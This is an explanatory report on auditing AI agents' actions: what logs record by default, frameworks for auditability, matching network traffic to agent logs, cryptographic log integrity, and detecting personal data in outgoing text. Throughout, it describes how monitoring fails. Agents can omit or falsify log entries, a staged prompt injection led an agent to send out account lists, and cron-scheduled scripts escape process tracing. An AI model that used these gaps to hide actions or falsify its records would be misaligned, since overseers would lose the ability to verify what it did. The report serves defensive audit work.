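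### What logs keep by default

By default, common logging tools record that an agent acted but not what it sent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines shared formats for monitoring data so that one company's tools can read data from another's software. The data comes in spans, each a timed record of one operation with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers operations including model calls, tool executions and calls to other agents.

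OpenTelemetry recommends recording the name of each tool an agent runs and, where available, an identifier for the call. Software leaves out the tool's arguments and results unless somebody turns them on, and the same is true of the model's instructions, input messages and replies. This content is opt-in because it is often sensitive and large, which raises legal questions and storage costs. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span.

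By default, the support agent's spans would show that a posting tool ran at 10:42:07 without an error. They would not include the summary or the ticket number.

The conventions also have no predefined operation for an approval or a retry, so developers have to add their own. The field for the model provider is a best guess. Many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and software written for that interface may record OpenAI as the provider even when the conversation went to another company. The server's address is better evidence of who received it. Operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of their spans. This is enough to find slow requests, but a one-in-ten sample would have a 90% chance of missing the ticket with the wrong phone number.

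Tool gateways can record more. *Log MCP traffic for autogenerated MCP Weather API tools*, a tutorial from Kong, which sells gateways, shows the log entry for one call made after a user asked a coding assistant about the weather in New York. The entry contains a session identifier, the tool's name, the latency, the response size, and the text of the request and response. The request includes what appears to be the access key for the weather service, so anyone who can read such a log may be able to use the key. Kong's gateway stores the text of requests and responses only if the operator enables payload logging, as Kong's *Observe MCP traffic for autogenerated MCP tools* describes.

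Even a privacy filter can add sensitive text to a log. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* describes a filter that removes personal data from messages and lists a log field that holds the original text of each item removed. Such a filter might keep the phone number out of the ticketing service but put it in the company's log.

According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft designed the audit log of its office software to hold only metadata about the Copilot assistant, not the text of prompts. Administrators can collect the prompts through a separate tool for legal investigations.

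### The Auditable Agents framework

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. Their framework has five dimensions:

- Action recoverability concerns what happened. The record has to include the action and enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage concerns the context. It depends on the share of phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers, that appear in the record.
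- Policy checkability concerns whether the action complied. Its measure is the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record.
- Responsibility attribution concerns who was responsible. It depends on the share of actions that an auditor can trace from the program that acted back to whoever started the work.
- Evidence integrity concerns whether an auditor can trust the record. Its levels run from no protection, through logs that only accept additions and logs whose entries are linked by cryptographic fingerprints, to digital signatures that an outsider can check. Even a signed log may lack events that nobody recorded.

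Action recoverability has two measures. Both start from the actions that matter for the organisation's policies, which the organisation defines for itself:

- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed fields in the record ÷ needed fields).

A field is needed if an auditor cannot reconstruct the action's outside effect without it.

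One support ticket involves six relevant actions: fetching the ticket, three calls to the model provider, the billing lookup and the post. If the log records only the tool name and time for the lookup and the post, its coverage is 2/6, or 33%. If the lookup needs four fields (tool, time, search term, records returned) and the post needs six (tool, time, recipient, ticket number, body, outcome), the log has half the needed fields for the lookup and a third for the post. Its fidelity is the average of the two, about 42%.

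Fidelity gives every field the same weight, so a log can score high while missing important information. A log that recorded everything about the post except its body would score 5/6 for that action, but an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the agent had sent out the phone number.

Nian and colleagues state this problem as a short proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that the agent must have approval before it uses a certain tool. Checking a log against such a policy can show that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the log has too little information to tell. If a field that the policy requires is missing from every relevant entry, the policy is undecidable, because a decision requires all the fields. They call this "not a deep result", but it means that logging more events of the same kind does not help.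 Without the body of each post, the company cannot check any summary for another customer's details, card numbers or passwords, whether it has logged one post or the 730,000 that the agent makes in a year. It could still check a rule against posting to unknown addresses, which needs only the recipient.

A log of an agent's calls can omit whether a policy allowed or denied each one. Amazon's gateway for agents has a log-only mode that evaluates each call against a policy but lets the call through. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* finds no visible difference between the gateway's log entries for allowed and denied calls. An auditor with only those entries could not count the calls that the policy would have stopped.

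When an approval entry is missing, the framework's coverage measure doesn't show whether nobody approved the action or the log doesn't record approvals. The framework covers only structural policies, so it can't be used to check whether a text could identify a customer, which depends on the text's meaning. Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough.

### A record that could show the phone number leaving

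For the support agent, the entry for the post would need roughly these fields. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry for the post | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 77120 | Which other entries belong to the same task |
| Actor and origin | Support agent, started by a new ticket | Who acted, and what prompted it |
| Time and attempt | 10:42:07, first attempt | Whether the post was a retry |
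| Tool | Add a comment | What kind of action it was |
| Recipient | The ticketing service's address, ticket 58213 | Which third party received the data |
| Ticket holder | Customer 1041 | Whose details the summary may contain |
| Body | Reference to the full summary in a restricted store | Whether the phone number left |
| Records read | Billing lookup at 10:41:58; customers 1041 and 2087; reference to the full result | Where the phone number came from |
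| Approval | No person; a standing rule allows comments on the current ticket | Who or what permitted the post |
| Result | Accepted as comment 9 | Whether the data arrived, and what to delete |

With this entry, an investigator can find the phone number in the body, match it to customer 2087's billing record, and see that the ticket belongs to customer 1041. If the log recorded only the tool and the time, the entry for this ticket would look the same as the entry for a correct one.

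The log also needs an entry for each of the three calls to the model provider, with a reference to the conversation the call contained. The restricted store is itself a collection of personal data, so legal duties apply to it.

### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, all using tools they developed. In one, their program Agent Audit searched the code of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for insecure patterns without running it. The program reported 617 security findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

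Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan looked for security flaws and did not measure how complete or accurate any project's logs were. The total number of findings is also uncertain, since only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When the team used a later version of the program to scan OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design.

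Another of the team's programs, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It scans the text in the arguments, applies the organisation's policies, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed log entry with the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, since a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

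Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the support agent's 4,000 tool calls a day would produce 48 false alarms. The timing results show that recording full arguments before each action is fast enough to be practical. The log can still be incomplete, because Aegis handles only the calls that pass through it and records the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation.

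The team also tried to identify which agent wrote each passage without using logs. Their method slightly shifts each agent's word choices according to a secret key, and an auditor with the right records can later test which agent's pattern fits each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 21.5% to 24.5% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Randomly picking one of four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure requires more than picking the right agent.

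This method works only if somebody installed it before the incident. It also requires control over how words are sampled from the model, which a customer of a hosted model may not have. An auditor with the leaked summary could confirm that the support agent wrote it, which the company would already know, but could not find out where else the text had gone. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such recovery cannot check policies or replace good logging. They have not yet audited a complete system on all five dimensions or examined any commercial products.

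### Gaps in commercial audit logs

Security researchers have found actions missing from the audit logs of two Microsoft products. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, from the security training company Pistachio, describes a flaw that one of its researchers found in July 2025. When a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file for that user. If the user asked Copilot not to link to the file, no entry appeared. A departing employee could have used this flaw to read documents without the log showing it. Entries could also go missing by accident, and the researcher noticed the flaw while trying to trigger ordinary log entries for a product test.

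Pistachio says that the chief technology officer of Zenity, another security company, had reported the same flaw a year earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, rated it "important", and told Pistachio that it did not plan to disclose the flaw. Companies that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete logs without knowing it.

The missing entries were for files read within the company, not for transfers to third parties. But if a confidential file later turned up outside the company, an investigator who searched the log for everyone who had opened it could wrongly rule out the person whose assistant had read it. Pistachio's account does not establish the cause, but the role of the link suggests that Microsoft's software wrote the entry when it prepared the answer instead of when it opened the file.

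Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examines a Microsoft product that companies use to build agents. Microsoft states that Copilot Studio logs administrative activities and users' interactions with agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four kinds of event that Microsoft had documented did not appear: changing the agent's login requirement, changing its detailed activity logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

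These gaps could have let someone with editing rights expose an agent's data without leaving a record. That person could have removed the login requirement, turned off detailed logging, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously from outside. The conversation would not have appeared in the main audit log either, because Microsoft records such interactions only for users who have logged in.

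Microsoft fixed all four events by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that they were appearing. In November, the events for changes to the login requirement and to the detailed logging were missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, and Datadog reported that the two events were still not appearing consistently. Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products, but Microsoft's fixes support their findings. Neither company measured how many entries were missing across Microsoft's customers.

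An organisation can test its own log in the same way, by carrying out a list of known actions with a test agent, waiting for the entries to arrive and counting how many appear. This gives the action coverage rate for that list. The list should include awkward variants, such as asking the agent to summarise a file without linking to it. The organisation also has to repeat the test, because two of the events Microsoft had repaired went missing again within about a month.

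## Matching network traffic to the agent's log

An investigator with captured traffic and an action log can use them for two tasks, attribution and comparison. Attribution means finding the step in the agent's work that caused a given connection. For the support agent, this would link the proxy's request at 10:42:07 to run 77120 and its billing lookup. Comparison means checking the whole log against an independent record of the same period for entries missing from either. In this case, it would show whether the agent made other requests that day that are not in its log.

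### Matching by identifier, time and content

Network traffic is easy to match to the agent's log if both records carry the same identifier. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, notes that OpenClaw's log marks the start and end of each tool call with identifiers for the run and the call. An investigator can look these up in other sources. A harness could also add the call's identifier to every web request it sends, for an inspecting proxy to record, but programs that the agent starts from the command line would not add it. Scheduled jobs are also harder to match because OpenClaw can run them in separate sessions, and it then logs their actions in separate files.

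Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match log entries to traffic by destination, time and content. Time alone is weak evidence on a busy system. The support agent posts a summary every 43 seconds on average. If posts arrive at random and the two clocks may differ by up to two seconds, about 9% of posts are close enough in time to another post to be confused with it. An agent that controls its own clock could also write false times. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, therefore recommends synchronising clocks and checking logged times against outside timestamps, such as those in a tool server's replies.

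Content is better evidence, and neither record has to store it. If the harness logs a cryptographic fingerprint of the summary and the proxy computes one from the text it forwards, matching fingerprints show that the two entries describe the same text. Both programs have to fingerprint exactly the same characters, so the proxy must first extract the summary from the web request that contains it.

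### Linking connections to model replies: AgentSight

Coding agents start many programs that add no identifier and leave no entry in the harness's log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that infers links between what these programs do and the model's replies. eBPF probes on the machine's encryption library copy the conversation with the model in readable form, and others in the kernel record when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter discards events from any process that the agent did not start, directly or through another program.

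AgentSight then uses three kinds of evidence to connect a reply with an event:

- Process ancestry: it keeps a family tree of processes, so it can trace an upload program back through the command line to the agent.
- Time: it looks for events that follow a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments: it looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the events that follow.

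Suppose the support agent's model replies with a command to upload a file called history.txt to a file-sharing site. A fifth of a second later, a program that the harness started opens history.txt and connects to that site. All three kinds of evidence then link the program's actions to the model's reply. AgentSight passes the linked events to a second language model, which checks them for signs of an attack and gives a confidence score.

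Zheng and colleagues tested this on a staged prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In three ordinary programming jobs, AgentSight added 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time, with an average of 2.9%.

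Zheng and colleagues describe the links as definitive, but they did not measure how many were correct. Process ancestry is good evidence that a connection came from the agent, but it is less useful for deciding which of two replies led to it. The time window fails if a program runs for a minute before it uploads anything.

### Following delayed actions: AgentLoupe

Ancestry also fails when an agent arranges for a program to run later. A coding agent might write a script and schedule it with cron, the Linux service that starts programs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which contacts an outside server. The script's parent process is cron, not the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards the event.

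Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by labelling the things an agent touches. When the agent sends a new prompt to its model, AgentLoupe creates a number for that exchange and assigns it to the part of the program that sent the prompt. The label then spreads in four ways:

1. A process inherits the label of the process that started it.
2. A file takes the label of the process that writes it.
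3. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the file's label, whatever its own parent was.
4. A network connection takes the label of the process that uses it to send data.

In the cron example, the script and the schedule both carry the label of the exchange in which the agent wrote them. Cron takes the label when it reads them, the script's process inherits it from cron, and the connection to the outside server inherits it from the process. An investigator who finds the connection can look up the label and read the prompt behind it. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in tables in the kernel's memory, not in the files, so restarting the machine before the job runs would presumably break the link between the connection and the prompt.

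Bao and colleagues staged this attack with Claude Code and traced the network connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In their other case, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing guidance for coding agents, and a later session read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

The team also timed three tasks, running each five times, and compared its tool with AgentSight on the same machine. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with monitoring than without it.

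| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code project | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing a program | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's cost comes from spreading labels. The negative figure suggests that chance differences between runs account for part of the results.

Two staged cases cannot show how often the labels are right, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the rates of false and missed links. False links are likely because a program that opens a labelled file receives the label even if it does not use the file's contents, and anything the program touches afterwards may receive the label as well. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each prompt and never replacing a newer label with an older one. AgentLoupe can also miss links,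 because it does not capture the prompt if the agent uses an encryption library that is incompatible with its probes.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows labels from processes to files and back. When a labelled process ends, the tool marks its parent too, even if no data passed between them. This means it misses fewer true links but accepts some false ones. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times. Because Agent-Warden does not record network connections, it could show that an upload program had read a file the agent wrote, but another tool would have to record the upload.

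These labels are also limited for data transfers because they identify the exchange that led to a connection, not the data sent over it. The support agent's conversation contains two customers' billing records, and a file containing either record would carry the same number.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

Attribution has to start from a recorded event. To rule out unnoticed transfers, an auditor also needs to know whether the log is complete, and cryptographically protecting the log does not show that it is.

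A hash chain links a log's entries so that later changes become visible. In Sharif's format, each entry stores a fingerprint of the entry before it, computed with the standard function SHA-256:

fingerprint stored in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 changes that entry's fingerprint too, so the person has to rewrite every later entry. Someone who controls the whole log can do this, but if the company regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outside party, that party can detect that the chain has changed. A digital signature also shows which key signed an entry and, if the key is safe, who wrote it.

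This protection is cheap and works well. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that combines hash chains with fingerprints published on a public blockchain. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. It added a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At six logged actions per ticket, publishing the support agent's fingerprints would cost about $100 a year.

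But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness, meaning that the log omits no event, from their goals. Their guarantee covers the events that the recorder receives, "not that all events reach the recorder". A log can therefore have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, and still be incomplete. If the support agent's harness posts a comment twice but logs it once, the next entry stores the fingerprint of that single entry, so the chain is intact even though the second comment is missing.

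### Three verdicts on a claim about an agent

Companies often make claims about everything an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what an auditor needs in order to check one. The claim has to name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor then has three possible verdicts, which extend those in *Auditable Agents* from a single action to a whole claim:

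- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao applies these verdicts to a fictional firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. For another, the only confirmation is in the agent's chat window. The server's list of approvals is complete for that period and has none for this email, so this email alone contradicts the firm's claim.

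Elsewhere in the case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check and lists three external emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no matching approval for the fourth email, but the auditor cannot reach a verdict until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows whether the agent sent it.

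Zhao also proves that signatures cannot reveal entries missing from a log. Suppose the agent sent three approved emails in March and logged them, but may also have sent an unapproved fourth that it left out. The signed log is identical in both cases, and every signature verifies, but the firm's claim is true only if there was no fourth email. An auditor who reads only that log can therefore never soundly return "supported". Depositing fingerprints with an outside party does not help, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted. A gateway that the agent does not control distinguishes the two cases, because its log contains the fourth email if the agent sent it.

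The proof assumes that the gateway's log is accurate and that the agent leaves out actions but never invents them. It also implies that contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it, because one proven violation is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires a record that would have shown any violation. The gateway's log is such a record only if the agent has no other way to send email.

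### Testing an outside log: Hearsay

Zhao's firm is a teaching example, and nobody ran its agent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in working software by examining the source code of 16 agent frameworks. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. At best, a framework kept an append-only log that it wrote itself.

The researchers then modified aider, an open-source coding tool, to write a false log while it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. They also had aider compute a hash chain over its log. The chain flagged none of the 28 falsehoods, because aider computed it from entries that were already false. A log kept outside aider flagged all 28.

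The outside log came from a proxy that copied every message between the harness and the model, and a monitor that recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Dai and colleagues compared this log with the harness's log. An entry found only in the outside log pointed to an omission, and an entry found only in the harness's log pointed to something invented or rewritten.

The comparison also exposed a logging fault that nobody had planted. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the log for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Rejected calls do not run, so these gaps hide no transfers, but they show that a harness can omit events without any attacker or dishonest operator.

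For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues fixed all their comparison rules before recording 84 new runs. They altered 66 of the resulting logs in one place each, and the comparison found 64 of the alterations. The comparison's search for invented entries flagged none of the 84 original logs. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool result that the harness had no reason to send back to the model. After the team added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained.

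Reading the log carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Given only the harness's log, one language model identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

An outside log can still contain false information if the harness gives the model false results. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness change failed software tests into passed ones before the model received the results. Both the copied messages and the harness's log then contained the false results. But the monitor had recorded each test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A separate record can also be used to check an outside log that its operator could rewrite. For the 84 runs, the model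 provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the outside log exactly.

All of these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The monitor recorded processes and files but not the contents of uploads, so the results measure how well a comparison detects false logs. They don't measure how well it finds data sent to third parties, because that requires the second record to include outbound traffic.

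### Logs that are complete by construction

Some designers try to make a second record unnecessary by building an agent that cannot act without creating a log entry. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework whose log holds the agent's entire working state. Each component waits for a certain kind of entry, then calls a model or a tool, and the framework logs the outcome as new entries. Later components work from those entries, so a step that goes through the framework cannot be missing from the log.

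The guarantee depends on every component using the framework for all its input and output. ActiveGraph does not enforce this in advance but relies on replay, which runs the components again and compares the new log entries with the old ones. Replay would catch a component that had read the computer's clock directly, because the time would differ. It would miss a component that had uploaded a file directly without logging it, because the entries would be the same, and it would also upload the file a second time.

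*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes recording an agent's requests from outside the agent. A separate program keeps the agent's login keys in secure hardware and signs each request to a service that requires a login. Since the agent cannot log in without this program, the program can record every such request. Ganesan has not yet built the design in full and acknowledges gaps in it. File edits and other local actions need no key, so their log entries come from the harness. An administrator can also stop the program, although the interruption would show in its record.

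Some sites accept uploads from anyone, which is the larger gap for data transfers. If the support agent uploaded a payment history to such a site, it would not need a key, so the authenticator would record nothing. The authenticator would have recorded the PixelLeak uploads only if the developers' machines held no other GitHub login. Its entries also list the action and the target but not the contents, so they would not show which screenshots were uploaded. Tallam likewise promises a complete record of every decision, which requires the governing software to be present at each step of the agent's work.

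A record is therefore complete by construction only for actions that have to pass the recording point. The claim of completeness is most convincing where the network itself forces actions through that point. In Hearsay's 84 runs, the logging proxy was the only way out of the network, and no other outside connection succeeded. A company could place the support agent's server behind a similar proxy. The proxy's record would then cover every request that left the server, if the proxy wrote an entry for each one and no request could pass while the proxy was down.

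### A two-way comparison for the support agent

With the server behind such an exit, the company can compare the harness's log with the proxy's record, but both first have to cover the same events. The billing lookup never reaches the proxy, so the company has to use the database's own log as the independent record. If the harness logs only tool calls, the 6,000 daily requests to the model provider will appear only in the proxy's record.

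The company then pairs the entries by call identifier or, failing that, by destination, ticket and time. It compares the fingerprints of the text in each pair. The table shows five invented results from one morning.

| Harness's log | Proxy's record | Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07, comment on ticket 58213, text a41c | 10:42:07, comment on ticket 58213, text a41c | Matched | The request left as logged |
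| 10:43:15, comment on ticket 58214, text 7be0 | 10:43:15, comment on ticket 58214, text d952 | Matched, but the text differs | The harness shortened its log entry or changed the text before sending it |
| No entry | 10:43:45, comment on ticket 58214, text d952 | Traffic only | The harness tried again without logging it |
| 10:44:02, comment on ticket 58215, accepted | No entry | Log only | The request bypassed the proxy, the proxy lost its entry, or the post never took place |
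| No entry | 10:46:10, 2 MB upload to a file-sharing site | Traffic only | A script that the agent started, another program on the server, or an intruder |

A log entry whose content differs from the network traffic can matter as much as a missing entry. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching the Montreal data-centre region when its tool call named Ashburn. The system in the paper compares an agent's own account with separate recordings of its tool calls, commands and file changes, and checks the inputs as well as the tool names. For ticket 58214, an investigator would need the full text of both versions to tell a shortened log entry from added data.

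The comment on ticket 58215 appears in the harness's log but not in the proxy's record, so it has to be checked against the ticketing service's log. If the comment is there, the request reached the service without appearing in the proxy's record, and other requests may have done the same. If it is not, the harness logged a success that never happened. Sharif's format has a field that shows whether a component wrote an entry before or after the action, which would help to identify an entry written just before a crash. However, an entry that says "accepted" should have been written after the action.

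The upload to the file-sharing site is the most worrying result, and the investigator can explain it by tracing the connection to an agent run. If the agent started the program that opened the connection, the program's parent processes lead back to the run. If cron started the program, a label on the script might identify the run. The investigator can then check that run for the file's data. If the agent copied the file to another machine and the upload came from there, comparing records would not reveal the upload unless the harness or this proxy had recorded it.

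The comment on ticket 58213, in the first row, contains the wrong customer's phone number. The harness logged the comment accurately and the proxy forwarded it unchanged, so the log and traffic entries match on the ticket, time and exact text. A comparison that looks only for discrepancies would not flag it.

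## Recognising personal data in what is sent

The harness's log and the proxy's record match for ticket 58213, so the company can discover the wrong customer's phone number only by examining the text that was sent. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools search outgoing content for sensitive data and raise an alert or block the transfer. They can examine each request in an inspecting proxy before it leaves, or search the logged text afterwards.

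Suppose the summary on ticket 58213 read as follows:

> Ms Okafor paid twice by card on 3 March. Phone: 020 7946 0123. Last payment: PMT-88203517, 2026-02-14, 42.50. She is the customer who missed three payments after her operation.

The first sentence is about the ticket holder. Everything after it comes from the record of another customer with the same surname.

Researchers often call such data PII, short for personally identifiable information, and they score detectors with two numbers:

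- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags.
- Recall = items of personal data found ÷ items present.

### Patterns and check digits

A pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as the three, two and four digits of a US Social Security number. The detector scans the text and reports every string that fits. Some identifiers also contain a check digit, which lets the detector reject most numbers that merely have the right length. Payment cards use the Luhn check, which works like this for the well-known test number 4111 1111 1111 1111:

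1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add everything up: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10.

One random number in ten passes the check, so a number that passes may not be a card number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose order number happens to be the one above. Only the words "order number" show that it isn't a card number.

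Phone numbers have no check digit, so a pattern matches 020 7946 0123 in the summary by its length and opening digits. The match does not show whose number it is. The payment reference would match only if the company had written a pattern for its own references, and nothing in the last sentence would match.

Pattern matching takes very little computing power. DataRobot's *PII Leakage*, the documentation for a pattern detector that scans agents' responses, describes the method as faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model for finding structured identifiers. It also warns that the detector will miss names and addresses in free text.

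False alarms are common where ordinary text resembles identifiers. *TIDES* (2026), a dataset of team conversations, first used pattern matching to remove personal data from its Korean part, with a false-positive rate of 91%. It then switched to a language model, which made far fewer errors but still left 375 corrections to make by hand in 48,697 segments.

### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition uses context to find the names of people, places and organisations. A trained model scores each word in a sentence for each category, then joins neighbouring words of the same category into one item. It can therefore recognise "Okafor" as a person's name without a list of names. But the two customers share that name, so finding it does not show that anything went wrong.

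The quality of the language model makes a large difference. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) combines patterns with a language model. The patterns helped it find 95.6% of Social Security, phone and card numbers. For items that have to be recognised by their meaning, it found between 84.4% and 97.9%, depending on the language model. The best combination missed 240 of 11,322 items, while two other tools missed 1,941 and 2,677.

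Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, also combines patterns with named-entity recognition, and many studies use it as a baseline. It tends to do badly on kinds of text it has not been configured for. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), it found up to 78% of the personal data in tutoring text, but its precision was only 0.23 to 0.25 because it flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. In *PIIBench* (2026), it found none of 23 card numbers despite having a detector for them. Invented card numbers often fail the Luhn check, which may explain this.

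### Fingerprints of known records

A DLP tool can also compare outgoing text with the company's own records:

1. The company takes the values it wants to protect from its billing database and writes each in a standard form, such as phone numbers without spaces.
2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each value, using a secret key, and stores the fingerprint with the customer's number.
3. The tool puts strings from each outgoing text into the same standard form, computes their fingerprints and looks for matches.

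The key is necessary because there are few possible phone numbers. Without it, someone who stole the list could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and recover the originals.

This method finds the payment record in the summary, and the phone number too if the company included phone numbers in the list. Each match also identifies customer 2087, whereas the ticket belongs to customer 1041, which a pattern could not have shown. Short values cause false alarms because thousands of customers may have paid 42.50. The company can therefore require two or more values from the same record to appear close together.

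Fingerprinting misses data that has been changed in a way the standard form doesn't anticipate, because any such change produces a completely different fingerprint. Agents routinely rewrite data, since summarising and translating are among their main uses.

| Text in the summary | Pattern | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 020 7946 0123 | Found | Found |
| +44 20 7946 0123 | Found, if the pattern allows country codes | Found, if the standard form removes them |
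| "oh two oh, seven nine four six, oh one two three" | Missed | Missed |
| PMT-88203517, 2026-02-14, 42.50 | Missed, without a special pattern | Found |
| "Her last payment was just over forty, in mid-February" | Missed | Missed |
| "Letzte Zahlung Mitte Februar" (German for "last payment in mid-February") | Missed | Missed |
| "The customer who missed three payments after her operation" | Missed | Missed |

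In the last row, the model has combined facts. The database holds a list of payments and perhaps a note about an operation, but no field states that she missed three payments after the operation, so the company has nothing to fingerprint.

Two studies of agents indicate how often matching exact values or known formats is enough to detect a leak. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents in 1,000 mostly synthetic workplace scenarios, each with private data that the task did not require. Of the leaks detected, 82% conveyed the meaning of the data without matching a marker or a known format. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) built on the same scenarios but found that exact or structured matching was enough in 57.5% of checks, while another 29.9% needed a language model to judge. The second study placed some values directly in structured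 fields, which probably explains much of the difference. An agent that copies fields between databases will leak more exact values than one that writes summaries.

### Randomness tests for secrets

Passwords and access tokens often have no fixed format, so scanners look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and the result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. For a string with k different characters, entropy is highest when all of them are equally common. Each share is then 1/k, and the formula gives

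H = −k × (1/k) × log₂(1/k) = log₂ k

A string of digits has at most ten different characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per character. A scanner with an entropy threshold of 4.0 bits per character will therefore never flag a phone number or any other identifier made only of digits, however long. Adding a plus sign and spaces raises the limit only to log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits.

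Lowering the threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the phone number in the summary would also flag the ordinary word "information". The phone number has an entropy of 2.85 when written without spaces, and "information" has an entropy of 2.91.

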